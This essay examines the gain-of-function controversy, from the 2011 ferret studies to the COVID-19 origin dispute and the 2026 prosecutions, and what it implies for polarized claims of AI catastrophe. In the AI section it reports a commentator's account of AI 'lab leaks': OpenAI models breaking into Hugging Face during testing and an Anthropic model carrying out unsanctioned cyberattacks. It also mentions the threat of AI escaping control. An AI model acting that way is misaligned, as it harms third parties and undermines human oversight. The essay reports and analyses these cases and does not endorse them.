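# What the gain-of-function controversy teaches about polarized claims of AI catastrophe

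## The gain-of-function dispute and why it is compared with AI

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits. Biologists do it routinely, and most of it is uncontroversial. The public dispute is about the small share of experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease in people. Scientists began arguing over those experiments in 2011, after two teams altered a bird flu virus. The dispute entered national politics when COVID-19 broke out in a Chinese city with a laboratory that studied coronaviruses, and American opinion on it now tends to divide by party.

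The episode comes up in arguments about AI because it is a recent case of experts warning that colleagues in other laboratories might cause a disaster. They gave the warning years before the COVID-19 pandemic, based on little data, and nobody has yet established whether the pandemic proved them right.

### What the term covers

The term "gain-of-function" is itself disputed. Virologists apply it to a wide range of experiments, many of them low-risk. According to *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, an essay in the American science and politics journal The New Atlantis, the phrase came out of policy debates and is not strictly scientific. Some experts prefer narrower names for the risky subset, such as "gain-of-function research of concern" or research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is a microbe likely to be both virulent and readily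 transmissible in humans, and an enhanced one is one that researchers have made more virulent or transmissible. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist who advised the US government on these experiments, estimated in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do work of that kind.

Officials have also changed the definition repeatedly. Gounder (2026), in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, counted six revisions in thirteen years, the latest on July 20, 2026. At two Senate hearings in 2021, the Republican senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then head of the US government's infectious disease institute, clashed over whether the United States had funded gain-of-function research in China. By the second hearing, each was accusing the other of lying (*Fauci and Paul, Round 2*, 2021). They disagreed partly about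 what the laboratory in China had done, but much of the dispute was about the term itself, since the same grant can meet a broad definition of gain-of-function research but not a narrow one.

Imperiale thinks the vagueness did lasting damage. In *Learning from The Gain of Function Experiment Debate*, his slides for a 2025 workshop on mirror biology, Imperiale (2025) contrasted two stages of the argument. In 2011 people discussed one particular experiment, but after 2019 they argued about gain-of-function research as a whole, without distinguishing its types. He advised the newer field of mirror biology, a proposed line of research on mirror-image versions of life's molecules, to make such distinctions clear.

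### The ferret studies

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has infected about a thousand people in two decades, usually through direct contact with birds, and has killed around half of them. It does not pass easily from person to person, which has kept the toll low. Two research teams, both with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, wanted to know whether this could change. Each found that an altered form of H5N1 could travel through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The New Atlantis calls these results the first demonstration that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Both teams recommended that governments prepare for a pandemic and that scientists do more such experiments.

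Word of the results spread before either paper was published, and the first dispute was over whether to publish them. The question went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that the US health department had set up in 2004. The board first recommended publishing the findings with key details removed. David Relman, a microbiologist who sat on the board, recalls that this decision was unanimous. Publishing them this way would have warned the world that the danger was real while withholding details a bioterrorist might copy.

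The compromise did not last. Early in 2012 officials called board members to Bethesda, Maryland, and gave them revised drafts, one of which a foreign government had judged too sensitive for post or email. Partial publication was no longer an option, so the members had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not at all. Fauci, whose institute had funded the work, and Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, argued for publication. The board voted to publish both papers, with Relman among the dissenters. Imperiale voted with the majority because he was persuaded that the findings would help health officials, but he told Undark that he went back to the airport exhausted, wondering what would follow if something bad did happen. One paper appeared in *Nature* that spring and the other in *Science* a month later.

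The research raised two separate fears that winter. One was that a reader might misuse the papers as a blueprint, and the other was that the altered virus, or a later one like it, might infect a laboratory worker and get out. The vote on publication dealt only with misuse. Concern about accidents grew because the experiments were going to continue.

Defenders said that such work shows which viruses to watch and helps governments prepare vaccines. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two teams, said the findings supported keeping stockpiles of bird flu vaccine. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, doubted that the benefits were so certain. He had noticed that a mutation that crippled an ordinary flu strain in the laboratory later gave an advantage to a drug-resistant strain that spread worldwide. If the same change can have opposite effects in different strains, a laboratory finding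 may mislead the people who use it for surveillance. Lipsitch's objection is a good reason to doubt confident claims of benefit, but it doesn't undermine Kawaoka's example, because the case for stockpiles requires only that the virus could adapt.

### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

For two years this remained mostly an argument among specialists. Then, in the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of safety lapses. In June dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. On July 1 staff on the NIH campus found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room. Soon afterwards it emerged that the CDC had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake.

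None of the three came from a gain-of-function experiment. They still mattered to the dispute, because the defence of the ferret studies rested on containment, and the CDC and the NIH publish the containment manual that American laboratories follow. (It grades laboratories by biosafety level, or BSL, from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest.) If those two agencies could lose track of smallpox, it was harder to trust an assurance that a well-run laboratory would not let a virus out.

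Lipsitch and a co-author had recently published a calculation of the pandemic risk based on infections that laboratory workers catch from material they handle. Prominent virologists said that the two had misread the data. In July he helped gather about twenty people, most of them academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted a moratorium. Others thought that was too hostile to experiment and preferred to ask for a rigorous weighing of risks and benefits before any further work. The meeting's two-paragraph statement used the second group's wording, and hundreds of scientists signed it. The statement got more publicity by chance, because the government had just dismissed the longest-serving members of its biosecurity board by email, one of them was at the meeting, and reporters were calling to find out why.

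Many virologists took the statement as an accusation. On a podcast that month, Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University argued that nobody can predict where the next good result will come from, so uncertainty about benefits is no reason to stop. His colleague Dickson Despommier wondered whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like" in its view of science. Racaniello and others published a rival statement under the name Scientists for Science, which expressed confidence in existing safety standards and also drew hundreds of signatures. The profession was now publicly divided, and a layman could not learn much about the size of the risk from either list of signatures.

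A few months later the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and certain coronaviruses so that it could assess the work and write a policy. The pause may have been broader than officials intended. Undark found that it halted some influenza projects that reviewers later judged low-risk. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, had a grant on hold for months over a strain he describes as low-risk, and Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu. The pause applied only to federally funded research. In 2017 the government lifted it and sent such proposals to a review committee inside the health department, which began a series of oversight policies that was still changing in 2026.

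### COVID-19 and the two hypotheses

The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. The pandemic killed an estimated 20 million people, according to the World Health Organization (WHO), as reported in The Express Tribune's *WHO says all Covid origin theories still open* (2025). Many of the earliest reported cases had links to a market in the city that sold live wild animals. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, a few miles from the market, experimented on coronaviruses, had received NIH money for some of its work and had a history of safety problems.

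Two explanations have competed ever since. Natural spillover is the claim that the virus passed from an animal to people outside any research. The lab-leak hypothesis is the claim that the pandemic began with a research-related accident in Wuhan, whether or not anyone had altered the virus. DiEuliis and Giordano (2022), in *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World*, found indications of both, and described the laboratory version as a worker catching the virus and carrying it out of the lab. They also held that ample evidence rules out a bioweapon.

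Political debate tends to combine the lab-leak hypothesis with two stronger claims: that scientists had made the virus more dangerous, and that American grants paid for the work. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a researcher caught an unmodified bat virus while handling samples, that would be a lab leak without gain-of-function research. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, treats it as well established that US money reached coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute through a nonprofit called EcoHealth Alliance. The NIH denies that any virus studied under its funding could have evolved into the one that caused the pandemic.

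Early in 2020, prominent scientists publicly rejected the lab-leak hypothesis in letters that later became a source of grievance themselves. By the spring of 2021 the hypothesis had wide press coverage and was the subject of a White House investigation, which left the intelligence agencies divided.

### Where the origin question stands in 2026

Nobody has settled where the virus came from, and the two communities that have studied the question most closely lean towards different answers. Most virologists who study how pandemics begin favour natural spillover. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), an NPR report, sets out their main evidence. Two papers in *Science* in 2022 mapped the earliest known cases and found them clustered around the Wuhan market, whereas a leak from the institute should have left a different pattern. A 2024 study in *Cell* placed the virus and susceptible wild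 animals together in one part of the market. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on these papers, put the odds of such clustering by coincidence at 1 in 10,000. In a May 2025 study of the virus's ancestry, reported by the Catalan newspaper Ara, Worobey and others argue that wildlife traders carried infected animals hundreds of miles from southwest China to city markets.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is Worobey's own, and it can be no more reliable than the list of early cases, which came from Chinese authorities who have withheld much other information. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market or identified the first patient. Worobey acknowledges that no infected animal has been found but says the rest of the evidence is among the best for any emerging virus.

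The case for a laboratory accident is more circumstantial, resting on the institute's location and safety record, Chinese secrecy, and the failure to find an infected source animal. A May 2020 assessment from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, declassified in 2026, found conditions at the Wuhan laboratory ripe for a possible release, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*. Several federal agencies, including the CIA, have since favoured a lab leak, with "low" or "moderate" confidence. Agencies use "low confidence" when their information is scant, fragmentary or of doubtful quality. When the Energy Department came to favour a lab leak, the virologist Angela Rasmussen objected in Michigan Public (2023) that its position added no new information supporting a laboratory origin. The agencies have published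 too little of their reasoning for outsiders to check whether she is right.

The fullest international review came from an advisory group of 27 experts convened by the WHO. After more than three years, the group concluded that the weight of the available evidence "suggests zoonotic spillover", meaning a jump from animals (WHO, 2025). It could not reach a firmer conclusion because China had not supplied hundreds of early viral sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan, or information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that neither his agency nor the group had seen other governments' intelligence reports, and that all hypotheses must remain open (CIDRAP, *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*). In February 2026, 23 of the 27 members restated their position in *Nature*. They opened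 by writing that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin, but that certainty must wait for more data (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *COVID's origins*).

The US government's public position is far firmer than its agencies' stated confidence. In April 2025 the White House published a web page, *Lab Leak* (2025), whose title calls a leak the true origin. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, released a set of documents with a press release from her office headlined *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, went through the documents claim by claim and found that none supported the headline. They contain no intelligence assessment that the research started the pandemic, she found, and identify no American-funded virus that became the pandemic virus. U.S. Right to Know, which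 takes the lab-leak hypothesis seriously, also judged that the press release went further than the documents. DiResta still considers both a lab leak and a natural origin plausible.

Some informed people have moved toward the lab-leak explanation. Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's COVID-19 response and had favoured natural spillover, said in the summer of 2026 that a lab leak was probably the cause, but that no one in the United States knows for sure. Axios' *We'll probably never know how COVID originated* (2026) states its conclusion in its title, which is hard to dispute because the first patient has not been identified. On the published evidence, natural spillover is the better-supported explanation, and a laboratory accident remains possible. Anyone who cites COVID-19 as a proven laboratory catastrophe, or the lab-leak hypothesis as a refuted scare, claims more than the evidence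 allows.

### The comparison with AI

A catastrophic-risk claim is a claim that an activity could cause mass death or a comparable loss, usually with little or no direct record from which to estimate the risk. Most such claims about AI are either that a capable model could help someone build a weapon they could not have built alone, or that systems able to act on their own could escape their makers' control and do great harm in pursuit of some goal. Such claims also come from inside the industry. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

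AI development resembles pathogen research both in its risks and in how it is defended. Both pose low-probability, high-consequence hazards (though some who warn about AI would not accept the word "low"), and in both the people best able to assess the hazard are the people creating it. Virologists defended their work by saying that they had to make a dangerous virus to prepare for one that nature might produce anyway. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, often say that powerful systems are coming regardless and that careful builders should be at the front.

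Both fields also look to the same precedent. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause on experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. Scientists voluntarily observed the pause, although no harm had occurred, and a conference at Asilomar in California then drew up safety principles. An essay in The New Atlantis notes that Asilomar has since inspired calls for caution over both gain-of-function research and AI. It also reports the criticism that the experts at Asilomar wrote their own rules and so kept out the public and the government.

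The comparison with AI breaks down in several ways. Pathogen research has a record of laboratory infections and a history of natural pandemics, so the route from accident to mass death is at least familiar, whereas no AI system has caused a catastrophe and researchers disagree about how one would unfold. A handful of American laboratories do the riskiest virology, historically with NIH money, so a president could halt much of it by withholding grants. Frontier AI developers rely on private capital and paying customers, so a president has no comparable funding to withhold. The AI debate more closely resembles the gain-of-function dispute from 2011 to 2017, when specialists argued over a disaster that had not happened. The period after COVID-19 provides evidence about how a society treats such warnings after mass death, when the cause is in doubt and people are looking for someone to blame.

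People have drawn three lessons from this history. The New Atlantis argues that scientists lost the public's trust by judging their own research and treating a political question as a technical one. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at Dartmouth, blames political attacks, which she told NPR aim "to sow distrust in science and scientists". On this reading, those attacks polarized the question. A more sceptical reading is that guesses about catastrophe should not set policy at all, because nobody can measure the danger well enough. Imperiale concedes that estimates of pandemic risk have large error bars, but he still wants experts to review dangerous experiments before they begin.

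## The view that scientists lost the public by judging their own research

M. Anthony Mills of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the fullest case for this view in an essay in The New Atlantis in the spring of 2025, when many people expected the new Trump administration to ban gain-of-function research. Mills asked why virologists, who had argued for their work in Washington for more than a decade, suddenly had no say over it. He answered that governing the research was "never a technical problem to be solved internally by specialists themselves" but a political question about how much danger a country will accept in return for knowledge or protection. In his account, specialists debated that question among themselves, in technical terms, until politicians took the decision away from them.

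Virologists constantly advised policymakers and defended their work on grounds of public health, but Mills faults them for doing so almost entirely inside expert institutions. He is nearly as wary of scientists who take moral responsibility on themselves. He quotes the essayist Irving Kristol, who wrote in the 1970s that scientists who talk about their moral responsibility usually "want more power than they have". On this view, even a conscientious profession is judging its own work if it writes its own rules.

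### The people who bear the risk

Medical ethics developed around experiments on people. A volunteer in a drug trial hears the risks and can refuse. An influenza experiment on ferrets has no human volunteers, so those protections do not apply, and regulators have treated laboratory infections mainly as a workplace hazard. In *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015) argued that this leaves a gap, because one infected worker could start an epidemic among people who have never heard of the laboratory. They proposed applying two requirements from the Nuremberg Code, the principles for human experimentation that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors. An experiment should promise results for the good of society that no other method can supply, and its risk should be in proportion to its humanitarian benefit. Mills notes that defenders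 of the research resented the implied comparison.

The complaint about consent appears most directly in *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis that the NIH commissioned during the funding pause. Selgelid reports the argument that it is ethically problematic for scientists to impose serious risks on the public without its consent or adequate input.

Nobody can ask several billion people for consent, and governments license many activities that endanger bystanders without asking each of them. Something has to replace individual consent, and people who accept the argument disagree about what. The two Nuremberg requirements amount to a stricter test, which a panel of experts could apply. Selgelid's framework goes further by including a principle of democracy, under which decisions should reflect, as far as possible, citizens' values and the risks they would choose to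 run. Mills wants something similar.

Refusing the research also leaves the public with a risk it did not choose. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Undark that policymakers were worrying about experiments far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in "nature's gigantic lab". If she is right, stopping the experiments could leave the public more exposed to pandemics. So the consent argument supports giving the public a say, but it does not show that the research should be stopped.

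### What a risk calculation can settle

The government used the funding pause to commission a study of risks and benefits, but the two sides could not agree on what it should include. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had called for an impartial, quantitative assessment not dominated by people with an interest in performing or funding the research, and said they expected it to find the influenza experiments unjustifiable. At a workshop, Ron Fouchier, the Dutch virologist behind the other ferret study, responded to Lipsitch's risk estimates by saying, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense."

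They also disagreed about benefits. Michael Imperiale, Arturo Casadevall and Don Howard wanted to count the general advance of knowledge, which they admitted was almost impossible to quantify, and thought it might justify taking more risk than usual. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that the promise of knowledge alone cannot justify a risk to other people's lives.

Better data could narrow the dispute over accident rates, but not the dispute over knowledge, which concerns what people should be willing to risk and for what. Even if both camps agreed that a programme had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of starting a pandemic and would probably bring a vaccine forward by a month, someone would still have to decide whether the benefit justified the risk, and virologists have no better claim to make that decision than anyone else. Mills says that experts can inform such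 a decision but cannot settle it. He thinks the argument over methods of calculation hid a moral disagreement. Selgelid's framework supports this view. It rates an experiment on eight dimensions, including the importance of the question and the fairness of who bears the risk, and it draws no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable work.

The usual reply is that laypeople lack the expertise to judge the research. Mills thinks this "doesn't go very far", because science operates only with public permission. But the reply deserves more weight than he gives it, because the experts were divided in 2014, and members of the public would still have had to decide which of them to believe, even after deliberating.

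### "Gradually and then suddenly"

Mills takes this phrase from Hemingway to describe how the virologists lost. From 2011 to 2024, American oversight of pathogen research tightened gradually, with virologists taking part in the process. The Biden administration's policy of May 2024 was the latest step. Six months later Donald Trump won the election, and he brought in advisers who wanted far more than another framework. Mills argues that before the pandemic, virologists had never made a forceful public case for their taxpayer-funded experiments, which most people did not know existed. Few people outside the profession therefore had reason to defend the experiments. A long-time critic of the research told him that virologists had failed to account for a second Trump victory, much as they had failed to account for a laboratory leak.

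The order of events also fits a simpler account. A pandemic killed millions, and the officials who took over American health policy believed that research had caused it. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, notes that health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and NIH director Jay Bhattacharya had both said so. Mills concedes that for anyone who believes this, the backlash "hardly requires explanation". A wider debate in 2014 might have left the public better informed, but it is hard to see how it would have changed what these two men concluded about Wuhan.

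Insularity does more to explain why virologists had so little credit to draw on when they objected. Laura Kahn, who spent 15 years in Princeton's science and security programme, told Undark that after COVID-19 they should at least have asked whether their field could have been responsible. In her view prominent virologists made the question taboo instead, partly through letters in leading journals. (The organiser of the best known, in *The Lancet*, had an undeclared interest.)

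### Critics inside science

Some microbiologists and epidemiologists hold this view, and they disagree about the remedy. David Relman, who voted against publishing the ferret papers, argued that scrutiny should begin with whether to do an experiment at all. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reproduces his list of considerations for a risk assessment, which includes justice, scientists' moral responsibilities and public trust. Relman and Lipsitch have mostly worked through official panels, journals and joint statements, and they have welcomed partial gains. Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus in the New York Times, though Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported his disappointment that the government would not give the public detailed information.

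Biosafety Now, a campaign group founded in 2023, opposed the same policy. It argues in its statement of purpose that creating pathogens more dangerous than those found in nature poses "existential risks to the public" and has few benefits, if any. Bryce Nickels, the Rutgers geneticist who co-founded it, told Undark that "a group of insiders" had for years made policy with the aim of not hindering research, so that even people who wanted more safety proposed mild rules. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the group, made the consent argument bluntly in *Spineless. Again*, writing that a few virologists collect the benefits while 8 billion people carry the risk.

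Wain-Hobson extends this criticism to Relman. In 2025, about 300 people met to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference. They agreed on red lines for bioweapons and mirror life but reached no consensus on dangerous pathogens or AI. Relman told the press that scientists needed to give a serious answer to outsiders who ask what on earth they are doing. Wain-Hobson called the remark "way too weak".

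The two camps differ most over who should replace the scientists as judge. In 2024 Senator Rand Paul proposed a review board, appointed by the president, with power to refuse federal funding for risky pathogen research. Nickels regarded it as a de facto ban and looked forward to it. Nicholas Evans, who had helped to set out the consent argument and had written the first draft of the Cambridge statement, feared that the board would allow political overreach. He suggested that the two sides of the 2014 dispute should unite against it. His worry also applies to Mills's remedy, because a decision taken away from scientists has to go to someone, and in Washington that usually means politicians or people they appoint.

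Trump's May 2025 executive order on gain-of-function research divided the critics again. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist and a leader of Biosafety Now, called it a "major step". Harvard Chan School's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution* quotes Lipsitch as saying he would have been "95% supportive" if the Bush or Biden administration had written it, but he did not trust this administration to carry it out. Biosafety Now had an ally in Bhattacharya, whom it had named to its leadership team before he ran the NIH. Even so, the NIH dismissed Nickels as an adviser that August, and he complained to Britschgi that the policy should be about "protecting the public, not protecting the scientists".

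### How closed the debate was

Mills makes the argument sound more private than it was. Starting in October 2014, the NIH invited written comments, which it later released in *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022). Anyone could read the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), which summarizes a workshop where both sides spoke. Fouchier and Imperiale also shared an article with Lipsitch and Relman, *Gain of function experiments* (2014), in which proponents and opponents set out their cases.

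The rulings, however, were much less open than the arguments. The health department's review committee worked anonymously. One team that applied for a grant in February 2022 told Undark that it had no template to follow and that its application was rejected in July 2024, partly on the grounds that so much time had passed. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the department shared information about its risk reviews with other federal bodies but not more widely.

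Officials had received advice to engage the public more broadly and make decisions more transparently. Selgelid found a clear consensus for both in the literature, citing Fauci among others. The evidence therefore supports a narrower charge than Mills's. People outside the field could follow the argument if they tried, but they could not see or influence the rulings. Some virologists still look to a technical remedy. In a 2025 *Nature* article, which Wain-Hobson criticised in *More dodging and deflecting*, three scientists proposed international biosafety guidelines as a key to regaining trust.

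Wider participation might also have polarized the question sooner. When Congress took it up after 2020, it was already tied to Fauci, China and the pandemic. Before then, neither party had claimed the issue. Obama paused the funding, and Trump's first administration replaced the pause with a review. Even in 2024, Paul's bill won 14 of 15 votes in a committee with a Democratic chairman. This suggests that a bipartisan settlement was possible before the pandemic, though it doesn't show how the public would have reacted in 2014 to hearing that laboratories were making bird flu more transmissible. Mills says only that scientists "might have had the chance" to secure a more lasting policy, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

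### From virologists to AI developers

Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, applied the precedent to AI in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), published on August 30. A month earlier, Fauci had declined to answer dozens of questions from senators about the pandemic, invoking his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). Borelli, who says he is an avid AI user but no "science guy," likens AI companies to the officials who funded gain-of-function research. He thinks both went ahead without adequate safeguards and that it is time for laypeople to weigh in.

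Borelli also describes what he sees as AI's own "lab leaks". OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks. Borelli assumes that research caused COVID-19, which nobody has established, but his comparison doesn't depend on that. The AI incidents look more like the American laboratory lapses of 2014, which caused no catastrophe but made assurances about containment harder to trust.

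Borelli approves of the July 2026 measure that ended federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. He calls it an executive order, but it was a policy that the White House science office approved under the May 2025 executive order, as the health department explains in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). For AI he proposes less extreme measures. He would make reports of AI incidents compulsory and extend the president's order on AI cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally. Later there might be "speed limits" on development, with an agreement that also binds China.

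The consent argument applies to AI with little change, since a model that escaped its makers' control could harm people who had never used one. The limits of risk-benefit analysis also apply, and they matter more because AI has no counterpart to the record of laboratory infections. The political part of Mills's account fits less well because AI companies, unlike virologists, have many customers, some of whom, like Borelli, want restraints but would oppose a ban.

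AI developers have also voiced their fears publicly. Borelli cites a statement signed by 1,370 employees of leading AI companies, warning that development could outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Hardly anyone outside biology had heard of gain-of-function research before the pandemic, so if the virologists' mistake was to leave the public out of the discussion, AI developers have not repeated it.

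Public warnings, however, do not let the public decide, or even give it the facts it would need to do so. A reader can follow every statement about AI risk and still not know what a company found when it tested an unreleased model. Borelli therefore begins with compulsory reporting, so that the government need not depend on "the goodwill of Silicon Valley". He looks to the Trump administration to impose it. By Mills's standard, that would be only a partial remedy, because rules a president makes alone involve no more public deliberation than rules scientists make for themselves.

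## The view that political attack polarized the question

Many virologists would reverse Mills's account. They think the public came to distrust their field because politicians and activists attacked it, and that this would have happened however scientists behaved. In their view, the evidence favoured natural spillover, but politicians had reasons to blame a laboratory. Scientists were then harassed, and the government cut funding for work that had nothing to do with Wuhan.

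Two statements in the *Journal of Virology* set out most of this view. *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023), written on behalf of 156 virologists, appeared in January as a new Congress convened and hearings seemed likely. The virologists accepted that a laboratory origin was plausible but saw no compelling evidence for it. They complained that a "small but vocal group" had conflated reasonable questions about laboratory safety with doubts about where the virus came from, and they feared that hearings would strengthen "an anti-science, fear-based movement". They pointed out that gain-of-function methods had helped to produce cancer treatments and a COVID-19 vaccine, and that several layers of review already covered the rare experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. In a clear example of the attitude Mills criticises, they argued that any new rules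 "should not be legislated" but decided by scientists with the relevant expertise, under oversight from Congress.

A letter from Speck, Mackenzie and colleagues (2023), *Statement in Support of* the call, followed in April. So did a rebuttal, *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, by Bahry (2023), a biologist at Carleton University in Ottawa. Bahry called the list of useful products a red herring, since "there was never any concern of a Johnson & Johnson pandemic". He wrote that none of the listed experiments that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen had led to an approved product. He thought virologists would do better to argue openly, as Racaniello had in 2014, that nobody can predict what research will yield.

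The second statement, *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis* (Alwine, Goodrum and colleagues, 2024), was angrier. It responded to coverage such as a 2024 *New York Times* essay by Alina Chan, a biologist at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which argued that the pandemic probably started in a laboratory. The essay appeared on the day Fauci testified to a House committee. Alwine, Goodrum and colleagues wrote that such coverage had persuaded much of the public of something for which there was no good evidence. They said this belief had led to threats against virologists, which were driving people out of research on emerging viruses, and they urged universities and scientific societies to push back.

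### Does the argument need the lab-leak hypothesis to be baseless?

Alwine and colleagues conceded that they "cannot currently disprove" a leak, in a passage that Science-Based Medicine's *How conspiracy theories like COVID-19 lab leak harm science and public health* quotes with approval. But they held that the two explanations need different kinds of proof. History, epidemiology and genetics can support natural spillover. Confirming a leak would require intelligence that the Wuhan institute had a precursor of the virus, and no agency had found any. The lack of such intelligence would count for more if China had opened the laboratories' records.

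Bahry attacked the evidence that the pandemic began at the market. He argued that officials had suspected the market from the start, so they looked for patients with links to it and for traces of the virus near the wildlife stalls. They took one sample outside a beef stall but ten, in early January alone, from a stall linked to raccoon dogs. To test whether a biased search could explain the clustering of cases, Worobey's team had dropped the cases nearest the market and repeated the analysis. Bahry replied that this cannot help if the search missed cases far away. He compared the test to surveying New Yorkers, discarding those who live nearest Central Park, and concluding from the rest that most of humanity lives around the park. Worobey's team considers bias an unlikely explanation, and some of the first patients whom doctors noticed, before the search began, did have links to the market.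 Bahry's objection weakens the case for a market origin but is not evidence for a laboratory origin.

Defenders sometimes claim more than this evidence supports. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist who sided with Alwine and colleagues, argued that nobody can advance the lab-leak hypothesis without assuming a vast conspiracy of scientists and officials in two countries. That is true of the versions in which American officials know about a leak and hide it, which Hiltzik rightly finds hard to believe. But if nobody noticed the leak, officials in Washington would have had little to hide.

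The complaint about threats still holds, because nobody should threaten a virologist even if the virus did come from a laboratory. The complaint in the second statement's title is different, because if a leak is plausible, arguing for one in a newspaper is ordinary debate. It becomes an attack only when the writer accuses particular people of things nobody has shown they did.

### What politicians had to gain

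Trump claimed during his first term to have evidence of a Chinese laboratory origin, and a Chinese government account answered him on Twitter, according to *“Thought I’d Share First” and Other Conspiracy Theory Tweets* (2021), a study of pandemic rumours. In April 2020 Trump personally ordered an end to the funding of Peter Daszak, whose nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance, had worked with the Wuhan virologists. KFF Health News' *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* (July 2026) described the order and quoted Trump's adviser Peter Navarro as saying that Fauci had "the blood of millions of people on his hands".

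A president criticized for his handling of the pandemic had an obvious reason to blame a foreign laboratory. His motive is an inference, though, and a politician can have a motive and still be right. Daszak gave KFF Health News another explanation for the recent campaign, saying that going after the scientists is politically expedient because most Americans now believe in a lab leak. If so, politicians were by then following public opinion as well as leading it.

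### How much harassment there was

There is plenty of evidence of harassment, but it doesn't show reliably how common harassment was. In 2022 the news staff of *Science* sent a questionnaire to 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19. Only 510 replied, about 5%, and 38% of those reported at least one type of attack. Only a small minority had faced intense harassment, according to the press release in Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic*. Alwine and colleagues cited the 38% without the response rate. Researchers who had been attacked were probably more likely to reply, so the true share could be much lower, though not below about 2%, because about 190 of the 9,585 reported an attack.

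Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed 359 American physicians, biomedical scientists and trainees that summer for *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment*. According to Becker's Physician Leadership's *2 in 3 physicians were harassed on social media*, 66% reported harassment on social media, compared with 23.3% before the pandemic, and 18% said someone had published their private information. The team recruited respondents through Twitter, so the sample probably overrepresents people who were harassed there. The rise is probably real, but the 66% figure may not hold for the whole profession.

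Neither survey shows that the lab-leak hypothesis was the cause of the abuse. Some people who targeted COVID-19 researchers thought the pandemic was a hoax, and others thought vaccines were dangerous. Similar abuse also predates the pandemic. Bennett and Dettmer (2022), in *New report on scientists “In the line of fire”*, noted that scientists in animal research and climate research had long received death threats. Even forestry researchers have stopped discussing their subject on Twitter because of hostility, according to interviews in *Coping with an antagonistic climate* (2025). The forestry case helps the defenders more than the surveys do. Foresters had not dismissed anyone's theory of a pandemic, so a field can evidently attract abuse without doing anything like that.

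The effect on research is harder to establish. Alwine and colleagues wrote that scientists had deferred or abandoned work that might help against the next pandemic. In *Public backlash against science communicators* (2026), another interview study, every participant reported knowing or suspecting that colleagues had censored themselves. But participants rarely described the silence as total or permanent, and some who withdrew came back.

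Scientists on the other side also felt pressure. In March 2021 Chan told Undark that challenging the natural-origin view was riskiest for established infectious-disease scientists with staff to support. She said she could do it because she was a postdoctoral researcher and had less to lose.

### Arrests, funding bans and budget cuts

By 2026 the defenders had stronger evidence than any survey, because the federal government was acting against virologists. In April FBI agents raided the home of David Morens, a 78-year-old former aide to Fauci, and took him to court in handcuffs. In June prosecutors charged Vincent Munster, who studies Ebola and similar viruses at an NIH laboratory in Montana, and a colleague with conspiring to smuggle mpox samples and lying to border agents. FBI tests confirmed that the virus in the vials was inactivated. A former senior CDC official told KFF Health News that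 he remembered reprimands for such lapses but no arrests. Both cases were still pending in July.

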